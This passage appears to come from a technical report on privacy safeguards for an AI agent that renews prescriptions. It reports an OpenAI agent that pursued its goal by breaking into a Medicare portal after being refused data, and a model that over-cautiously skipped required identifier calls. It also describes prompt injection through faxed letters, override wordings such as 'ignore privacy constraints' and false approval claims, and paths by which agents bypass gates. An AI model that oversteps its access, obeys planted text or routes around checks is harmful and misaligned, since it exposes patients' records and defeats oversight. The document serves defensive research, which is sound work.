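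People can make these inferences too, but a language model is trained on a great deal of medical text and can compare hundreds of entries in seconds. Several heart tracings ordered "for QT monitoring", with no listed drug to explain them, would be a strong hint. The agent might then write "possible opioid treatment" in a draft that goes to the insurer. No policy check would stop this, because the agent never opened a restricted record.

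The order or number of search results may also reveal information about restricted documents if an EHR ranks all documents by relevance and only then removes the restricted ones. Thornton and colleagues therefore specify that the search component return only document identifiers and that the policy check run before any text is fetched. They did not measure how much ranking would otherwise reveal.

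De-identification instead keeps the medical facts and removes whatever identifies the person. The clinic's software could replace the patient's name and record number with invented codes before sending text to the vendor's model, then restore the originals in the reply. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques, Oualha (2025) calls this reversible pseudonymization and considers it weaker than full anonymization. Anyone who obtains the table linking codes to names can undo it. Deleting the identifiers still leaves a risk of linkage, in which someone matches the remaining details against another dataset. In a small town, there may be only one 54-year-old woman who takes both citalopram and methadone.

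Developers usually score de-identification tools on the share of identifiers they find, and a high score can be misleading. If a long chart contains 500 names, dates and other identifiers, a tool that finds 99% of them misses about five, and one full name may be enough to identify the patient. Removing identifiers still helps protect against a leak at the vendor. It doesn't settle what information the agent may access, because references to methadone remain in the text and the clinic has to link the agent's answer back to the patient before anyone can renew her prescription.

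### When hiding a drug is dangerous

The main objection to segmentation is that it can hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In the citalopram case, the agent checks the medication list for interactions, finds none and prepares a renewal at 40 mg. The covering physician sees a routine request with no warning. If she signs it, the patient keeps taking citalopram with methadone, and nobody at the clinic thinks to order a new heart tracing. The EU regulation acknowledges that restrictions "could have life-threatening consequences".

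The most promising remedy is a safety service that reads the whole record and returns only an alert. Rothstein and colleagues describe clinical decision support that scans the entire record, including the hidden part, for drug interactions. The service would run inside the clinic, receive the proposed citalopram prescription, find the methadone in the record and report a serious interaction without naming methadone.

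This has some practical problems. Interaction checkers generally work from coded medication lists, but the methadone is mentioned in a letter, so a person or a program would have to extract it first. The service also doesn't have access to the current dose, which is in the addiction clinic's EHR.

An alert can reveal the hidden drug. If a patient's visible list has no other QT-prolonging drug, a QT warning on citalopram rules out most candidates. An agent that can call the service freely could learn more by proposing drugs it doesn't intend to prescribe. A warning about naltrexone, which blocks opioids, would strongly suggest that the patient takes an opioid. The service should therefore accept only real draft prescriptions and send its alerts to the physician, not the agent. The physician can then open the letter under her own permissions. She needs the details anyway, because she can't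 decide from "serious interaction with a hidden drug" alone whether to renew the prescription, reduce the dose or order an ECG first.

Patients find it hard to give informed consent in advance to hiding a drug. A patient who hides her methadone today can't know which medicines another doctor will propose in three years, and few patients know that an antidepressant can affect the heart. Still, consent seems a simpler answer, and EU law relies on it. Under EU law, patients who restrict their data are asked to accept responsibility for clinicians not being able to take it into account.

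Rothstein and colleagues make a similar point about people who let researchers read all their future records. A healthy 25-year-old may agree easily, then develop a condition she would rather keep private and forget that she signed. They propose a time limit on consent, such as five years. For prescribing, asking again when the information is needed would be better. The patient in the citalopram case has already agreed to share the letter and is waiting for a reply, so the clinic can ask her what else she takes. The clinic should not make the renewal depend on her giving every program access to her addiction records, since consent under that pressure would mean little.

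A third possibility is to tell the clinician that something is missing. This would at least stop the agent and the physician from treating an incomplete list as complete, but it would also disclose something about the patient. If most people who restrict their records do so because of addiction, HIV, mental illness or abortion, a curious receptionist can infer a lot from "some information is restricted". The EU has decided against such notices for this right, and DG SANTE confirms that clinicians using the shared service will not see one. This protects privacy well, but physicians using the service will not be able to tell whether a medication list is complete.

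A clinic can avoid part of this dilemma by showing the same warning for every patient. If the agent always reports that the medication list may be incomplete, and always asks about other medicines before it prepares a drug with dangerous interactions, the warning reveals nothing about any one patient. Many people who have withheld nothing will have to answer an extra question, but that seems reasonable for a drug like citalopram. The question also catches medicines that are missing for other reasons, such as when another hospital prescribed them.

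None of these remedies is enough alone. The best arrangement for the citalopram renewal is probably to let the safety service and the treating physician read the letter, but not the agent or the vendor, and to ask the patient. Hiding a current medicine from the prescribing clinician is much harder to justify than hiding it from software that prepares a draft.

### What the agent remembers

A policy check controls what an agent receives, but the agent may keep the information afterwards. Thornton and colleagues' design does not cover the repetition of earlier material. An agent can hold patient data in the text of the current session, notes it saves for later sessions, stored copies of tool results (caches) and search indexes built from documents.

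Suppose the covering physician asks the agent to summarize the methadone letter, and the clinic's policy allows it. An hour later, a receptionist uses the same session to ask why the renewal is late. The agent can answer from the text it already has, without sending a new request for the software to check. A cache can cause the same breach even if the model makes no mistake. If it stores results by query alone, the receptionist's search for "recent letters" may return the physician's results.

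Information can also pass between patients. An agent that works through thirty renewal requests in one session has access to thirty patients' records, and it might attribute one patient's methadone to another, which would be both a privacy breach and a prescribing error. An agent can also reuse information for a purpose the patient didn't agree to. A patient may have agreed to share her addiction records only for treatment, but an agent that saves a summary of them could use it the next month in a payment request to her insurer.

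The most reliable protection is to start a new session for each patient and task, and to delete the working text at the end. If the clinic needs a cache, it should store each result under the patient, the requester and the purpose, and check permission again whenever the agent reads it. A summary should carry the strictest label of any record it draws on. The clinic also has to be able to find these copies, because if the patient withdraws her consent and the clinic hides only the letter, the agent can still read about the methadone in its summary.

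One drawback of deleting an agent's memory is that the agent may ask the same patient about her other medicines every few months. But a fact that matters for her safety shouldn't exist only in the agent's notes, where her physician may never see it. If she tells the agent that she takes methadone, the agent should tell the physician, who can confirm it and add it to the medication list with a suitable label. Other clinicians can then find it, and the clinic's access rules apply to it.

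## Checking each data request before it runs

Access rules and labels determine which records the renewal agent may read, but not which of them a particular task needs. For example, the agent's laboratory scope covers an old HIV test as well as the potassium and magnesium results needed for a citalopram renewal. A gate can make that distinction because it checks each proposed tool call and allows or blocks it before the call runs.

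### Permission and need

An agent's request for a record is weak evidence that it needs the record. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a temporary failure. An agent whose search for a potassium result times out might therefore ask for the whole chart.

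HIPAA doesn't require a check on every data request, since hospitals can comply by limiting access according to staff roles. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) describe requiring each request to be necessary as a stricter rule that a hospital may impose on its agents, not a legal test. An unnecessary request therefore doesn't automatically violate HIPAA.

It can also be unclear what the minimum is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions sufficient for each of many office tasks. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's interface and 3% on Google's, there was more than one such set, and the alternatives always permitted different operations. The citalopram case has the same problem. The agent could learn about the methadone from the addiction clinic's letter or from a urine drug screen, and each would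 reveal things that the other wouldn't. Someone at the clinic has to decide which source is preferable, because the choice can't be calculated.

### How a gate works

Suppose the renewal agent wants to read the patient's letters:

1. The model writes the tool call. The software around the model holds the call instead of running it.
2. That software sends the gate the proposed call, the stated task and the clinic's policy. It may add other facts, such as whether the renewal request is still open.
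3. The gate compares these and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask".
4. If the answer is "allow", the call goes to the EHR, which still checks the agent's token. If it is "deny", the agent receives a refusal and can try something else. If it is "ask", the call waits for a person.
5. The software records the call and the outcome.

The gate never receives the letters. If it read them to decide whether the agent should, the gate itself would be accessing PHI unnecessarily. The drawback is that the need for one record sometimes depends on what another contains. A low potassium result is a good reason to look for a heart tracing, but a gate that hasn't seen the result has to rely on the agent's report of it.

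The stated task must come from the software that started the work, for the same reason that the purpose in a token request must. The "ask" outcome needs care too. *POLAR* (2026), a gate that can approve, veto or escalate a call, has an option to search the user's recent messages for a word of consent and approve the call if it finds one. With this option on, a patient's "yes" to a question about her pharmacy could release her records.

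### The silent access experiment

Lee and colleagues tested whether medical agents retrieve patients' identities for tasks that don't require them. They generated 100 synthetic patients and gave each one canaries, which are invented identifiers that software can later find by exact match. The agents had three tools. One returned ten identifier fields, including name, social security number and address, and its description restricted it to tasks that explicitly required such information. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers.

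Each trial combined a patient with a task, a policy and a way of wording the request:

- **Nine tasks.** Five needed only clinical facts: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking drug interactions. Four needed an identifier, for example to look up a medical record number.
- **Four policy levels.** An adversarial condition told the agent to gather everything with every tool. The next level had no privacy policy. The third told the agent to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, and the strictest was an institutional policy based on the minimum necessary rule.
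- **Seven wordings.** One was a plain request. In the others, the user claimed to be a senior medical auditor, demanded FHIR output, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull the full record first, or claimed that a revised protocol had approved every tool call.

Lee and colleagues used all seven wordings for the clinical tasks (14,000 trials) and five of them for the identifier tasks (8,000 trials). They ran this set of 22,000 trials five times, with varied phrasing, on each of three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus. Because of the cost, they ran it only once each on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 17 runs total 374,000 trials.

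Every trial had two phases. In the first, the model chose which tools to call. In the second, it wrote its answer from whatever the tools had returned and could make no further calls. This let Lee and colleagues compare what an agent retrieved with what it disclosed. For the clinical tasks, they calculated two rates:

$$\text{tool invocation rate} = \frac{n_{10} + n_{11}}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{silent access rate} = \frac{n_{10}}{N}$$

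$N$ is the number of trials, $n_{11}$ is the number in which the agent called the identifier tool and a canary appeared in the answer, and $n_{10}$ is the number in which it called the tool but no canary appeared, which is silent access. Qwen3.6-Plus, for example, had 216 silent trials out of 3,500 under the strictest policy, a rate of 6.2%. Dividing the silent access rate by the tool invocation rate gives the share of unnecessary calls that someone reading only the answers would miss.

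Three of the models made unnecessary calls fairly often. The first two columns of figures below leave out the adversarial condition:

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |

Under the strictest policy, the tool invocation rates of these three models fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Depending on the model, 48% to 93% of the remaining calls left no identifier in the answer. A good answer about kidney disease wouldn't mention a social security number even if the agent had looked one up, so checking answers can't show that an agent retrieved only the minimum data it needed.

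GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls in 20.9% of trials in the adversarial condition, in 0.51% with no privacy policy, and in none at the other two levels. Claude Opus 4.8 made none at any level. But when told to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the identifier calls that its tasks required. It would still get a perfect privacy score if only unnecessary calls were counted. In a clinic, skipping a required call could mean failing to confirm a patient's date of birth before discussing her prescription.

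The wording of the request strongly affected how often the models silently retrieved identifiers. With a plain request and either of the two privacy policies, none of the three weaker models did so. Under the strictest policy, nearly all silent retrievals followed either an order to ignore privacy constraints or a false claim of approval. Qwen3.6-Plus silently retrieved identifiers in 38.2% of trials with the false claim, while GPT-OSS-120b did so in none of them but was vulnerable to the order to ignore privacy. An instruction to pull the full record first, which a busy doctor might give, led to one silent retrieval across all three models.

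This makes the overall rates less alarming for ordinary use. Few nurses type "ignore all privacy constraints". The false claim of approval is more worrying because hospital templates and workflow messages are full of approval language, and an agent can't verify the claim from the text alone. Lee and colleagues tested these claims only in the user's own message, so the results don't cover prompt injection through a document.

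The extra data didn't clearly improve the answers. Another model graded the answers on a four-point scale, and those from trials with an unnecessary call scored about the same as the rest. Two model graders agreed only modestly, so a small benefit may have gone undetected.

### Three gates compared

Lee and colleagues then took 5,188 identifier calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy and submitted them to three gates. The tasks required 3,832 of the calls and did not require the other 1,356. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged its own calls in the first gate, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them in the second. The third gate was a fixed rule that allowed or denied each call according to the type of task.

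| Gate | Unneeded calls wrongly allowed | Needed calls wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Different model | 0% | 0.574% |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the clinical trials. The same-model gate cut that to about 0.02%, and the other two gates eliminated it. All 12 calls that the same-model gate wrongly allowed came with the order to ignore privacy constraints. A model that has followed a bad instruction may also fail to block the resulting request, which is a reason to use a different model for the gate.

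These error rates are the best that could be expected of such gates. Lee and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether clinical and laboratory data alone would suffice, then gave the two model-based gates the same criterion. The fixed rule used the sorted labels themselves, so it could not make a mistake, but a real clinic would not have those labels. Clinicians did not check the labels, and the researchers tested needed calls only with the plain and urgent wordings. They did not test what happens when an agent retries after a refusal.

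The experiment also tested an easier question than many that a clinic would face, since it is usually obvious whether a task needs a social security number. Checking drug interactions was one of the tasks that needed no identifiers. The citalopram renewal is largely the same kind of task, so a gate could safely block the identifier tool. But the sensitive fact in the renewal is the methadone, which is clinical information. Most doctors would say that a safe renewal requires it, while the clinic may have good reasons to keep it from a vendor's model. A rule that allows whatever the task needs doesn't resolve that conflict.

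### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest control is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to access only what it needs. This requires no extra software and applies to everything the model does, including steps that a gate doesn't check. It can also greatly reduce unnecessary access, as the strictest policy did for the three weaker models in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

How well privacy instructions work depends heavily on the model. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested whether three older models put unnecessary private details into their tool calls during everyday tasks. Explicit privacy instructions with examples cut the share of calls containing such details from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. A hospital whose vendor changes the model can't assume that the old instructions will have the same effect.

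Complicated rules can also interfere with the agent's work. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provided an early demonstration, using a hospital access test of 316 examples built from a public intensive care database. Each example paired a clinical question with one of three roles: physician, nursing or general administration. The agent was supposed to refuse if the answer required a database or column that the role couldn't access. With the access rules in its own prompt, the agent made the right decision on 66% to 88% of examples, depending on the model. On questions it should have answered, it granted access and answered correctly only 3% to 60% of the time, even though Xiang and colleagues had chosen questions that it could answer without the rules.

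### Gates that use a model

GuardAgent was a second agent that read the access rules, wrote a short program to check the first agent's actions against them, and ran the program. It made the right decision on at least 98% of the hospital examples with every model tested, without affecting the first agent's answers. A simpler check, in which a model judged the actions without writing code, was right on 92% to 98%. In one mistake, a nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses couldn't access, and the model added it to the list of databases the nurse could access.

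Running the comparison as code removes that kind of mistake. The advantage was smaller with the newest model tested, at 99.1% against 98.4%. GuardAgent also tested only whether a role could access a database. A physician's request for data irrelevant to the task would have passed, so the high scores don't show whether such a check can enforce minimum necessary access.

The most detailed figures from actual use come from coding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that replaces human approval of a coding agent's riskier actions. The gate first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The second stage reduced unnecessary blocks but let more overstepping through, since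 the quick judgment alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the oversteps.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The same mistake seems likely in a clinic, where a gate might treat "Please sort out my prescriptions" as permission to contact the addiction clinic.

Anthropic's gate receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from persuading the gate to make a bad decision, and it keeps out malicious text from documents. Lee and colleagues gave their model-based gates the agent's reasoning, which may have made those gates easier to persuade. Hospitals have another reason to follow Anthropic's design. After a few steps, an agent's reasoning will contain PHI from earlier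 results, so sending that reasoning to a gate run by a second vendor would disclose PHI to that vendor too.

Anthropic has since strengthened the gate. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the gate blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled study and now has "hard deny" rules that a user's request can't override. Anthropic sells the product, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, the model-based gate is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, while the HIPAA configuration starts with manual approval.

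Model-based gates also take time and can stop more harmless actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared fixed rules with the same rules plus a model that checked anything the rules hadn't blocked. Each model check took about 1.6 seconds, while the rules took about 2 milliseconds. Adding the model raised the share of harmless actions stopped from 2.3% to 9.0% on one benchmark and from 2.1% to 4.8% on another. The model was often cautious because it lacked context, such as whether a system was a test copy.

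Agents can complete fewer tasks with a faster model-based gate. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), a fast gate took 1.33 seconds to review each normal task, and a general-purpose model took 4.80 seconds. Neither let through any of the violations in the test. But agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the fast gate and 57 with the slower one, mainly because the fast gate refused more actions. Some of those refusals may have been correct.

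Narrower questions probably make checks on data requests more accurate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) replaced broad judgments with rules about individual properties of an action and used ordinary software to combine the answers. Its central finding was that explicit policy boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms. A clinic could similarly ask a model whether a request concerns a current medicine, then use a rule to decide whether to allow access.

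### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, takes almost no computing power to run and sends no patient data to another company. Writing the rules used to take the most effort, but a language model can now draft them. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model translated a written policy into rules once, using 40 model calls. Ordinary software then applied the rules in about 3 microseconds per decision. A model-based gate on the same kind of work needed 347 model calls across 250 simulated tasks.

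Fixed rules can also catch mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied tools that carry out any correctly formatted request, even if policy forbids the result. With one inexpensive agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a forbidden state without producing an error message. Rules that checked the database before each change prevented the known types of violation. They added little when the tools themselves enforced the policy, so a clinic should first find out which requests its prescribing system already blocks.

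The weakness of fixed rules is that somebody has to anticipate each situation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule can still be wrong, and recommends testing rules with scenarios written by people who didn't write the rules. For example, a rule that blocks all letters during renewals would hide the methadone every time.

Fixed rules are a better choice than a model-based gate when the task has a known type, such as a renewal. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend not offering the agent an identifier tool when the task type rules it out. A model-based gate is worth using when the task arrives as free text, for example when a physician asks the agent to "look into why she's so tired".

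Fixed rules and a model can also work together. In a pilot, *AgentTrust* consulted the model only when the rules had returned a warning or called for review. Compared with consulting the model on everything the rules hadn't blocked, this kept about 80% of the reduction in missed dangers and added about 30% as many false alarms. A clinic could use the same arrangement, provided that the model may turn an "ask" into a "deny" but only a rule or a person may turn a "deny" into an "allow". Otherwise a persuasive message could lead the model to override the fixed rules.

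### Filtering before retrieval

A gate that can only allow or deny is awkward when a request is partly justified, such as when an agent needs one letter but asks for all of them. Tallam's reference architecture addresses this by separating the decision from its enforcement. A "reasoning plane" evaluates the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents it is acting for, and what it has already done in the session. Four other planes then enforce the decision: network, identity, endpoint (the machine the agent runs on) and data.

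Before a search runs, the data plane limits which records it can return. In Tallam's healthcare example, an agent that summarizes a patient's cardiology history can retrieve only that patient's relevant records, even though its EHR connection would allow much more. Filtering the results afterwards would be too late if the agent had already read them. It would also protect only the answer, and Lee and colleagues showed that an agent's answer does not reliably indicate what it has retrieved.

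Besides allowing or denying a call, the reasoning plane can pause the agent, escalate to a higher authority such as a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back earlier actions. It can also take into account what happened earlier in the session. For example, after the agent reads a restricted letter, the plane can remove the agent's ability to send messages outside the clinic. A gate that checked each call in isolation might allow both the reading and the sending.

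The architecture still depends on a policy that defines which records are relevant to cardiology. In the citalopram case, a filter for "medicines and heart disease" would probably exclude a letter from an addiction clinic, and the agent would get no sign that anything was missing. Filtering makes a bad definition of relevance harder to notice, so the agent should at least be told which types of record the filter excludes for every patient.

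Li and Xu built working software that modifies calls by examining the information an agent is about to send to a tool and removing or generalizing whatever the tool doesn't need. Suppose the renewal agent queries the pharmacy's dispensing history and fills in an optional "reason" field with "checking for interaction with methadone". The pharmacy would then learn about a drug it has no record of. Deleting the reason prevents this and still lets the agent get the dispensing history, which it wouldn't get if the call were denied.

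On 307 real tool calls, the software reduced a weighted score of unnecessary private data by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call remained valid. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds. The basic version found only about 43% of direct identifiers. An optional component raised that to 74% but added another 26 milliseconds of delay. Rewriting is suitable for optional text fields, such as the reason for a query, but not for prescriptions, where a small change to a dose or date could harm the patient.

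### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate can check only the calls that pass through it. If the renewal agent can also run code, it might open its own database connection and bypass the gate without intending to.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's software can act and identifies which of them a control would check from each of several positions. A simple gateway between the agent and its tools is certain to check only one path, calls to tool servers over the web. If local tool servers also go through the gateway, it checks three. A check inside the agent's own software covers five. Most of the products the paper classifies are in positions that cover few of these paths.

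Five paths bypass every control that sits above the kernel, the core of the operating system. They include a job that the agent hands to a scheduler and a background process that keeps running after the original call has ended. Combining several of these controls still leaves all five paths open, because none of the controls covers them.

A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but with much less information. It might detect that a program opened a file, but not which patient the file concerned or what task the agent was doing. In practice, the one kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested checked only seven of 15 test actions and missed all seven tool calls.

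Their experiments tested only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the analysis comes from studying the designs. An action also counts as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision. Even so, the list of paths is useful to hospitals. Vendors tend to say that their product checks every tool call, and a hospital can use the list to ask what else the agent's software can do.

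The simplest way to keep a renewal agent from bypassing the gate is to give it very few other capabilities. It doesn't need to run code, start background jobs or open its own network connections. If the gate's software also holds the EHR token and the agent's software never does, an action that bypasses the gate reaches the EHR without credentials.

### A gate for the citalopram renewal

In the invented case, the clinic knows the type of task in advance, so it can use fixed rules for most calls. The gate allows the searches the agent's five scopes were meant for but rejects requests for laboratory results other than potassium and magnesium. The agent has no tool for retrieving a social security number.

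If the gate refuses a request for letters and gives the reason, it can reveal what the restriction was meant to hide. Toyoda and colleagues mention a published attack that extracts information from refusals. The gate should therefore give the same reply to every request for letters during a renewal, whether or not any exist, much like the standard warning that a medication list may be incomplete.

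The tool that saves a draft prescription can have a different kind of rule, one that checks a single fact in the patient's record. Before saving a draft for 40 mg of citalopram, the gate could check the date of the latest ECG. If the clinic required an ECG from the past year, this patient's fourteen-month-old tracing would change the outcome from "allow" to "ask". The covering physician would then look at the case before a draft existed, even though neither the gate nor the agent had any information about methadone.

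That rule would also stop renewals for many patients who take no other drugs and have healthy hearts. The clinic's physicians and pharmacist should decide whether citalopram is risky enough at that dose to justify the extra work before anyone writes the rule.

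## Containing an agent that is misled or leaves its task

An agent can cause harm without anyone changing its permissions. A sentence in a faxed referral might lead the renewal agent to do something no physician asked for. Or the agent might pursue its assigned goal in a way nobody authorized, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 when it broke into an Australian health statistics portal. A gate will stop some of these actions, but it can misjudge a call, and some actions never pass through it, so a clinic also needs defenses that limit the damage once the agent has gone wrong.

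### How text in a record becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A developer can mark where a letter to the clinic begins and ends, but nothing in the model reliably enforces that boundary, so the model sometimes follows a sentence in the letter as if the clinic had written it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants such a sentence on purpose. The attacker doesn't need an account at the clinic, because the clinic accepts faxes, referrals and portal messages from almost anyone. Bettelheim reports that experts worry about an outsider using prompt injection to make a physician's bot look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems.

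Suppose a scanned letter in the invented case contained an instruction for any software reading it to send the patient's medication list to an outside address. The agent's token already lets it read the list. If it also has a messaging tool, its permissions let it send the list too.

Injected text can mislead an agent without containing a command. A false note that "cardiology agrees no further ECG is needed" looks like something a clinician would write, and it could lead the agent to leave the old ECG out of its draft. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss the note.

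### A medical test of the defenses

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested defenses against both kinds of text. They used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient and ask for a decision. Each attack added one passage to the end of the record, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight types of passage gave the model an instruction, and six tried to persuade it. An attack succeeded if it changed the system's answer from the correct one to the attacker's.

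The researchers tested single models and two systems in which several models discuss a case. Every model in the discussion reads the same record, so discussion may not catch a bad passage. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded in 61% of cases against a system called MDAgents and in 52% against the model alone. With Qwen3.8-27B, they succeeded in 22% of cases against the other system and in 29% against the model alone.

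These are the results for MDAgents. Accuracy without an attack indicates what each defense costs in ordinary work:

| Defense | Attack success, Qwen | Accuracy without attack, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy without attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 89.3% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 90.5% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Detector (PromptGuard 2) | 18.7% | 89.3% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
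| Filter that removes suspect text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 90.7% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Model trained to resist injection (Meta-SecAlign) | not tested | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Checking judgments against findings | 3.7% | 89.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

The specially trained model had the worst trade-off, since it lost almost 20 points of accuracy and still followed most of the attacks. The accuracy column doesn't reflect that the detector gives no answer for any record it flags. In a clinic, anyone who could get a suspicious sentence into a chart could therefore delay a renewal until a person dealt with it.

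The last row is the researchers' own defense. It grew out of an odd finding: when they asked a model separately to check a passage it had just followed, the model rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. The defense works in four steps:

1. A model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. It checks whether any judgment could have influenced the system's decision. If none could, the decision stands.
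3. Otherwise, it compares each judgment with the findings alone.
4. It removes the unsupported judgments, and the system decides again.

Sakib and colleagues report that the defense also held up against attackers who knew about it. But it relies on the findings in the record. An invented normal ECG would give the checker false evidence, and a genuine warning might look unsupported if the finding behind it is missing. Suppose the addiction clinic wrote "please don't raise her citalopram" because of the newer ECG in its own EHR. The primary care clinic has no finding to support that advice, so the defense might delete it.

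The defense was also less effective on free-text answers. *MPIB* (2026), a medical benchmark with 9,697 test items, includes cases with unsafe advice placed in the documents a system retrieves. On 582 of those cases, Sakib and colleagues' defense cut the share of harmful answers from 27–33%, depending on the system, to 12–20%. None of these tests gave the models tools, so they don't measure how often an injected letter would make an agent send a prescription or leak a record.

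For agents with tools, a fair test has to count completed tasks as well as blocked attacks, since an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) measures the share of tasks an agent completes with and without an attack, and combines the attack results in a ratio:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{attack success rate}}{\text{share of tasks completed under attack}}$$

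For example, a defense that lets 2% of attacks through while the agent completes 40% of its tasks has a risk of 0.05. One that lets 3% through while the agent completes 75% has a risk of 0.04, so it gives more useful work relative to the danger. A clinic shouldn't choose by this ratio alone, because no number of completed bookings can make up for one dangerous prescription.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

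All of those defenses try to recognize or resist bad text, and some always gets through. A different approach is to build the agent so that text from outside can't choose its actions. For the citalopram request, that could work as follows:

1. The patient's message goes to a reading model that has no tools.
2. The reading model fills in a fixed form with the drug requested, chosen from a list, and the number of tablets left.
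3. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects anything that isn't a listed drug or a plausible number.
4. A second model receives the form and the clinic's description of the task, and proposes the tool calls. It never reads the message.

The separation protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. An attacker who fools the reading model can, at worst, put a wrong value on the form, but that can be serious. If the same arrangement handled the addiction clinic's letter, a false but plausible methadone dose would pass every check.

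It also makes the agent less flexible. If the patient ends her message with "the methadone clinic put my dose up last month" and the form has no field for other medicines, the second model never receives the most important fact in the case. The form therefore needs that field and a box for "the message contains something else" that sends the original to a person. A clinic with many unusual messages will save less staff time, which is probably an acceptable trade-off for prescriptions.

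### Tracking where data came from

Even an agent that reads only genuine letters can send their contents to the wrong recipient. Information-flow control tags each piece of data with who may receive it and whether it came from a trusted source. A clinic's data segmentation labels can specify who may receive it.

Suppose the covering physician lets the agent read the methadone letter. The software marks the letter's contents as restricted to treating clinicians. If the agent then mentions methadone in a query to the pharmacy, code outside the model checks the destination and blocks the query before it runs, because it may contain restricted data. The code doesn't have to work out whether the agent was trying to be helpful or following an injected instruction. The software can also track where data came from, which helps prevent bad actions. If a dose came from an unverified fax, the code can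 refuse to enter that dose in a prescription until somebody confirms it.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system with two layers. The first gives the agent instructions and functions for handling private records, and relies on the agent to cooperate. The second is code that tracks which private records the agent has encountered and checks the destination of outgoing data, even when someone has persuaded the agent to share it. The paper argues against putting all the rules in the prompt, because attackers manipulate how the agent interprets those rules.

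Data is harder to track through a language model than through an ordinary program, where a tracker can follow values as they are copied. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a model can also paraphrase data, let it influence a decision without repeating it, or carry it into a later session through stored memory. For example, the renewal agent might request an ECG "for QT monitoring" because it read about the methadone in the letter, even though the request never mentions methadone. Their tracker, NeuroTaint, looks for this kind of influence. On 400 scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks, it detected flows substantially better than FIDES, an earlier system. Such a tracker will still make mistakes, because deciding whether one text influenced another takes judgment.

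The cautious alternative is to treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as if it contained the letter. This catches any leak of the letter within the session, but it would stop the agent from even telling the pharmacy that the patient wants a renewal. Splitting the work between two sessions helps, because one can read the letter and report to the physician while the other, which never receives the letter, deals with the pharmacy.

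*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) argues for enforcing such policies in the systems that hold the data, so that they don't depend on each agent's developer. FlowGuard, an early version of this approach, adds little overhead. A hospital could then apply its EHR's rules even to agents it bought. But the EHR can't enforce those rules once data is on a vendor's servers, so the software around the agent would have to help.

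### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research questions. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI intended the model to answer from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that on June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

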